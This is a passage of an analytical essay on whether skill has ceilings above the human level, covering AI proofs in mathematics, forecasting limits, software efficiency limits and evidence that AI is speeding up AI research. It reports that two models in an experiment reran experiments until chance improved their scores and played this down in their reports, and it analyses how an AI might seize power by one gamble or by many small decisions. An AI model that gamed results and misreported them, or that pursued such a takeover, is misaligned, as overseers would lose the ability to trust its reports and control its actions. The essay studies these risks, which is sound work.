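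By October the lead was much larger. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture. Fortnow wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Aaronson noted that humans had so far understood almost none of them. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. This hypothesis extends Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which generations of mathematicians had failed to prove.

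These results leave little doubt that there is headroom above human mathematicians, but how much is harder to say. The model behind the October release solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, so it must have failed on more than 3,300 if the 372 were its only successes. These failures may reflect the model's limits, since an unsolved problem can still have a proof. People also contributed to some of the successes. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster reported related progress with Alpöge only hours before OpenAI announced its solution to a famous problem about fluid flow in September. Their progress was based on an approach that two other mathematicians had started. The results therefore measure what machines can do with ideas people have already published.

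### Contests in which opponents adapt

In some contests the standard rises as the competitors improve. Spammers and spam filters, for example, keep adapting to each other. If both sides improve by 100 Elo points a year, each keeps scoring 50% against the other, so the score doesn't show their progress. A match against a stored copy of the opponent from four years earlier would show it, because the current version would be 400 points stronger and score about 91%.

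A game with fixed rules, such as chess, has a ceiling even if the players adapt. But burglars, advertisers, traders and armies can invent new moves, so nobody can list all the possibilities and work out the best strategy. That is a good reason to expect no final level of skill in such contests, though one side can still reach a limit. For example, Shannon proved that an eavesdropper can learn nothing about a message from its encrypted text if the sender encrypts it with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Greater intelligence wouldn't help a codebreaker who has only the encrypted text, though a superintelligent one could still try to steal the key.

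A lead over rivals can also disappear without anyone reaching a ceiling. A trader who discovers a pattern in share prices profits from it until others find it too and their trades remove it. The trader's returns would flatten even though everyone in the market had become more skilled.

### Cost, checking and usefulness

Progress can stop long before a task's ceiling if further results require too many resources. In mathematics this must happen eventually, because some theorems have proofs too long for any computer to write down.

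Checking proofs is already a burden. The Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take about 200 days. A computer can check the steps, but a person still has to make sure that the statement it checked is the intended one. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result with a slightly weaker bound. Fortnow's (2026) catalogue in *OpenAI Math Collection* shows that some of the October results had no Lean version, so people had to check those proofs themselves.

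Understanding a proof takes longer than checking that it is correct. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without help from AI. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) replies that people write confusing proofs too, and that readers who get stuck can now ask an AI model to explain. Understanding proofs may therefore take less work as the models improve. Khanna and his co-authors, for example, first verified the AI's ideas about spanning trees and then simplified them.

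Results in a domain may keep improving after the improvements stop being useful. OpenAI's method for multiplying whole numbers, as improved by others, has a running time of about n (log n)^(1−κ), with κ = 2^(−14.38). For numbers with a billion binary digits, this saves about 0.016% over n log n, even if the new method has no extra overhead. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow asks what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. He was more hopeful a month later in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), writing that an efficient method for every problem in NP would help cure diseases. The two posts are compatible, since a faster route to a cure could be valuable even if slower routes exist.

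### How near is a proof of P ≠ NP?

Proving P ≠ NP would remove the assumption behind the Max-Cut limit and many others. Experts who have seen the same results disagree about how close a proof is.

Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he could "feel in my bones" that a proof was not far away. Two results that week had changed his mind. One was a proof that the exponent for matrix multiplication is above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The other was a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each published on 23 November. VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants are easy to compute even for large matrices, but the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the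 permanent of an n × n matrix grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far above the proved minimum, so the exact limit is still unknown.

Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient program fails, including every possible neural network, and he sees no good approach. He explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why the algebraic result may not help much. Circuits that only add and multiply could be far weaker than ordinary computers. For example, a fast random test can check whether such a circuit always gives zero, but the similar question for a simple circuit of AND and OR gates is as hard as any problem in NP.

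A reader named Patrick objected in the comments that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months. He compared P ≠ NP with the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. That conjecture must also have looked hopeless at first, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it.

Fortnow's past forecasts give some reason to doubt his timing. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove a set of hardness assumptions in the near future. One of them, a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved ten years later. He also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs within five years. But his technical objection doesn't depend on how well he forecasts, and Aaronson's feeling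 doesn't answer it. The matrix result and VP ≠ VNP both concern arithmetic on numbers, and neither gives a way to reason about everything a computer can do with bits.

An intermediate result could help settle the disagreement. Fortnow describes a version of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Proving it would be easier than proving P ≠ NP, but still a major advance. If AI systems prove it within a year or two, Aaronson's optimism will look well founded. If they keep proving algebraic limits but make no progress on ordinary circuits, the obstacle Fortnow describes is probably real.

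## What do ceilings in single domains imply for forecasts of superhuman AI?

Forecasts of superhuman AI are mostly about whether machines could outcompete people across broad areas such as science, business, politics or war. A ceiling in one domain affects such a forecast only if skill in that domain helps determine who wins. The ceiling in checkers, for example, matters little because playing perfectly doesn't give anyone much power. People disagree about the ceilings for skills such as strategy, persuasion and research, which nobody has measured.

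### The case that ceilings will restrain AI

Success in the world often depends on predicting complicated things, such as how a rival will react or which product will sell. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises the argument that this limits what intelligence can achieve. The number of possibilities to consider grows rapidly as one looks further ahead, and many predictions also need exponentially more measurements. A mind with a thousand times a person's computing power might therefore see only slightly further ahead. Few important contests resemble chess, where nothing is hidden from either player. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this argument when they claim that trained people are already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion.

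A single unpredictable step can also make a plan unreliable. Suppose a superintelligence is certain to get nine of a plan's ten steps right, but the tenth depends on a government decision that nobody can predict or influence. If the government is as likely to refuse as to agree, the plan has a 50% chance of failing.

Research on human experts gives this view some support. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians performed well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and clinical psychologists performed badly. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later concluded that experts can trust their intuition only where stable links connect what they observe to what happens next. They thought long-term political forecasting had almost none. If decades of practice don't help people at a task, more intelligence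 might not help either.

But a lack of feedback could explain much of the same pattern. An intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right, and so learns little from experience. An AI system could practise on thousands of past cases whose outcomes are known. Human experts' poor record in a field therefore doesn't show where the field's ceiling is.

### The case that people are far from a general limit

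Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from evolution that human intelligence is unlikely to be a ceiling. Our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years, and civilisation followed soon afterwards by evolutionary standards. If a less intelligent ancestor had been able to build a civilisation, it would probably have done so first, so people are likely to be near the lowest level of intelligence that can build one. It would be a strange coincidence if that were also the highest level possible. Brains also have to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and computers face neither constraint.

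This argument, like others about intelligence in general, can't settle how much room for improvement a particular task has. It is also about unaided brains, while AI competes with people who have computers, libraries and large organisations.

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* compares people with machines task by task. The processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime, because evolution never prepared people for multiplication. Chess engines have a much smaller lead, probably because chess involves patterns that brains handle fairly well. The essay says people may be near a limit on how cleverly anyone can run a research programme, but says there is no evidence for this. That is a fair reply to someone who assumes such a limit, though the long stall in matrix multiplication records shows that a lack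 of evidence tells us little about where a limit is.

Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but argues that people may not be close to them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that identified the first superforecasters. In the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.125 and the other participants 0.185, on a scale where lower scores are better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The ordinary participants' performance was therefore not the limit. However, these results don't show how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could be, and Sotala notes that accuracy on geopolitical questions falls towards chance three to five years ahead.

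Someone can reject a general limit near the human level and still expect AI progress to stall for a while. *But won't we run out of data*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky's book, grants that AI techniques may hit "some sort of wall" before superintelligence. Such a wall would be a method plateau, which would delay superhuman AI without ruling it out.

### Which skills decide outcomes

Both cases can be right, but about different skills. Predicting a foreign leader's decisions may have a low ceiling, while software engineering and mathematics may have a high one. If so, a forecaster who thinks that who gains power usually depends on political judgement will expect less from superhuman AI than one who thinks it usually depends on technology.

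Some technologies are much harder to develop than others. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become but neglected how difficult particular inventions are. It proposes choosing one technology, making explicit assumptions about the number and ability of AI workers, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. For example, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double within weeks.

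Physics sometimes makes such estimates possible long before anyone builds the technology. In 1903, 41 years before the first rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that rockets burning gunpowder could not. Epoch AI says it picked successful examples, so its examples don't show how reliable such estimates usually are. But the estimates can show whether a forecast depends on more intelligence or on something else, such as materials, energy or time.

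### When small advantages add up

A low ceiling may still leave AI with a small advantage, and a small advantage can be worth a lot to someone who can use it many times. Suppose one bettor wins 55% of even-money bets and another wins 50%, and each stakes one dollar on each of 1,000 independent bets. The first expects 550 wins and 450 losses, a profit of $100, while the second expects to break even. The standard deviation, the typical amount by which luck changes the first bettor's number of wins, is

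√(1,000 × 0.55 × 0.45) = 15.7

To end without a profit, the first bettor would have to win at least 50 fewer bets than expected, which is more than three standard deviations. The chance of that is about one in 1,000.

| Number of bets | Expected profit at 55% | Chance of a profit at 55% | Chance of a profit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | 55% | 50% |
| 10 | $1 | 50% | 38% |
| 100 | $10 | 82% | 46% |
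| 1,000 | $100 | 99.9% | 49% |

(The chances are lower for ten bets than for one because a bettor often breaks even over ten.)

The advantage grows faster if the bettor can reinvest. Someone who stakes a tenth of their current money on each bet, winning 550 and losing 450, ends with 1.1⁵⁵⁰ × 0.9⁴⁵⁰ (about 150) times the original sum.

The result depends heavily on the bets being independent. If the outcomes have a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, for example because they all depend slightly on the economy, the chance of a profit after 1,000 bets falls from 99.9% to roughly 83%. If one election decides them all, the 1,000 bets amount to a single bet. The result also requires opponents to keep accepting bets after they start losing.

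A shop that sets prices for thousands of products can benefit from a small advantage much as the bettor does. But a government makes few decisions about whether to go to war, and one mistake may be disastrous, so it can't benefit in the same way. Likewise, an AI system that gets only one chance to seize power is hardly better off with a 55% chance of success than with a 50% chance. Low ceilings therefore protect more against a single gamble than against a gradual takeover of markets or institutions through many small decisions.

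### Speed, copies and ways around a ceiling

Even after accuracy reaches its ceiling, AI can be faster and cheaper than people. If a team of experts needs a week for a forecast and an equally accurate machine needs a minute, the machine can answer about 10,000 questions in that week. Its owner can get expert-level forecasts for decisions that people now make by guesswork. Sotala also suggests that an AI could investigate every part of a question at once and share the results between the parts, while a person who investigates one part may lose track of the rest.

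Running more copies of an AI system doesn't reduce irreducible error. A thousand perfect predictors of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time will all predict heads, and all will be wrong whenever it lands tails. Speed is also less useful when results are slow to arrive, as they are in elections and clinical trials. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. As some stages of research became easier, the bottleneck moved to later ones, such as testing and checking.

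Trying things can sometimes replace predicting, as when a mediator keeps revising an offer. A drug company that can't predict which of 100 compounds will work can test them all. If the ten-step plan needs only one government to agree, the superintelligence can approach five. If each has a 50% chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

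These ways around a ceiling have drawbacks. Testing 100 compounds takes laboratories and time. If the first government to refuse warns the other four, the superintelligence may get only one attempt. How much protection a ceiling gives therefore depends partly on who controls the resources needed to get around it and how quickly others notice and respond.

### How much further could AI software improve?

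Room for improvement probably matters most in AI research, because better AI can improve performance in every other domain that hasn't reached its ceiling. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. The loop can't continue forever, because a given computer can run only a finite number of programs, and one of them must be the best.

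Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far away that limit is. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The estimate has two parts:

1. A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ basic calculations. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would need 10²⁹ for its training. If a calculation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, software that learned as efficiently as a person would need 100,000 times less computing power.
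2. The brain isn't the limit either. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, they could learn from better material, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought estimates that these factors allow a further improvement of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ times.

Together the two parts give a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ times, with a midpoint of 10¹², or a trillion. The first part depends on a guess about GPT-6 and on treating calculations in brains and computers as equally useful. The second depends on a judgement about learning systems that nobody has built. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the true figure could easily lie outside the range.

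Forethought's estimate for computer chips has a firmer basis because it uses Landauer's limit, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Forethought assumes that each calculation erases about ten bits, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. That is three million times the roughly 10¹³ that chips can do today, but chips of the current kind may improve only about 200-fold. Even Landauer's limit might not be final, because it would not apply to a computer that never erased information.

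A simple model shows how the distance to the software limit affects a feedback loop. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and twice the efficiency means twice as much research per day. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the AI workforce four times as productive. The next doubling requires twice as much effort, but the work goes four times as fast, so it takes half as long and progress speeds up. If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

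Near the limit, r must fall towards zero because there is little left to find. If r falls by the same amount with every tenfold gain in efficiency, progress will have stopped speeding up by the time r reaches 1, well before the limit. The table gives the total gain in software efficiency when r reaches 1.

| Distance to the limit | If r starts at 1.2 | If r starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 30 times | 30,000 times |
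| 10¹² | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 10¹⁵ | 300 times | 30 million times |

In this model, the starting value of r matters more than the distance to the limit, because progress never speeds up if r starts below 1. Forethought likewise warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that AI algorithms will probably reach their limits, as computer hardware is already doing. Forethought agrees that progress will eventually plateau, so the two differ mainly over how far away the plateau is.

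Effective compute is also not the same as skill. Even a trillionfold increase would not help anyone predict the toss of a fair coin, and nobody knows how much it would improve political forecasts or persuasion.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR investigated how fast Anthropic was improving its models over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified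 tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders can't fully check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. The size of the speed-up also depends on how the index spaces its scores, which is partly arbitrary.

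*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores of public models alone could be read as one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. The paper also reports METR's conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If that is right, AI research at Anthropic is not yet close to a ceiling, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

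METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

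software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, ten times as much research labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast if computing power stays the same. When Tadepalli allows for growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. If he is right, a feedback loop that relied on smarter AI alone would be weaker than METR's 80% suggests, and the supply of chips would matter more.

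The amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce is weaker evidence. They merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if standard economic assumptions hold and the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and AI models could easily write longer code that does no more.

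Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But METR measured only one increase in pace, so we can't tell from it whether the next will be larger or smaller. A better method can also raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop. On three measures of AI progress, Epoch AI got the best fit from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast, but at a constant rate. These models first appeared in 2024, so they probably don't explain the whole change at Anthropic since October 2025.

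The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities and faster launch schedule. In this approach, AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark is weaker evidence of acceleration than METR's study, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Progress could also be no faster than before even if AI contributes a great deal to it, for example if ideas are becoming harder to find.

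AI looks less impressive when tested on whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seemed to copy older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

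Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they played this down or left it out of their reports. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. However, the models had to match a published success, which most human research projects would probably also fail to do, and the experiment covers only one invention.

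These failures are compatible with a doubling of research speed at Anthropic. If AI does half of a research team's work almost instantly and people do the other half at their usual pace, projects take about half as long, even though the AI could not complete any of them alone. But however good the AI becomes at its half, the team can't work more than twice as fast until AI can do some of the remaining work. If that work is choosing and carrying out new ideas, the current limit looks like a method plateau, since people can already do it.

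### How to use a suspected ceiling in a forecast

A forecaster who suspects a ceiling should usually spread probability over several possible levels for it instead of choosing one. For example, suppose the best human teams have a Brier score of 0.12 on geopolitical questions, where lower is better, and nobody knows the best possible score. A forecaster might assign these invented probabilities.

| Best possible score | Probability | Headroom below 0.12 |
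|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 40% | 0.01 |
| 0.09 | 40% | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.07 |

The average headroom is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.03, and nearly half of it comes from the least likely row. Someone who assumed that people were close to the limit, at 0.11, would expect a third as much headroom and would be unprepared for the one-in-five chance that AI could more than halve the best human score.

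The table also shows how to respond to a surprising result. If an AI system scores 0.10 on enough questions to rule out luck, the first row must be wrong, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 67% and 33%. The average headroom below the new score is 0.023. Someone who had predicted a single stopping point of 0.11 might just move it to 0.10, much as demographers revised their limits when life expectancy kept passing them.

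The distribution over headroom should be narrower where the evidence is stronger. For forecasts of the weather on a particular day six weeks ahead, almost all the probability should be near zero. For AI software, the distribution should extend beyond both ends of Forethought's range. The forecaster needs to estimate separately how quickly AI will use the headroom, since a method plateau or a shortage of chips could delay gains for years.

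Headroom in one domain is evidence about headroom in others that rely on the same skills. Negotiation and military strategy, for example, both depend on predicting what other people will do. If AI turns out to be much better than people at predicting political decisions, forecasters should also raise their estimates of headroom in negotiation and strategy, even before anyone has tested AI in those domains.
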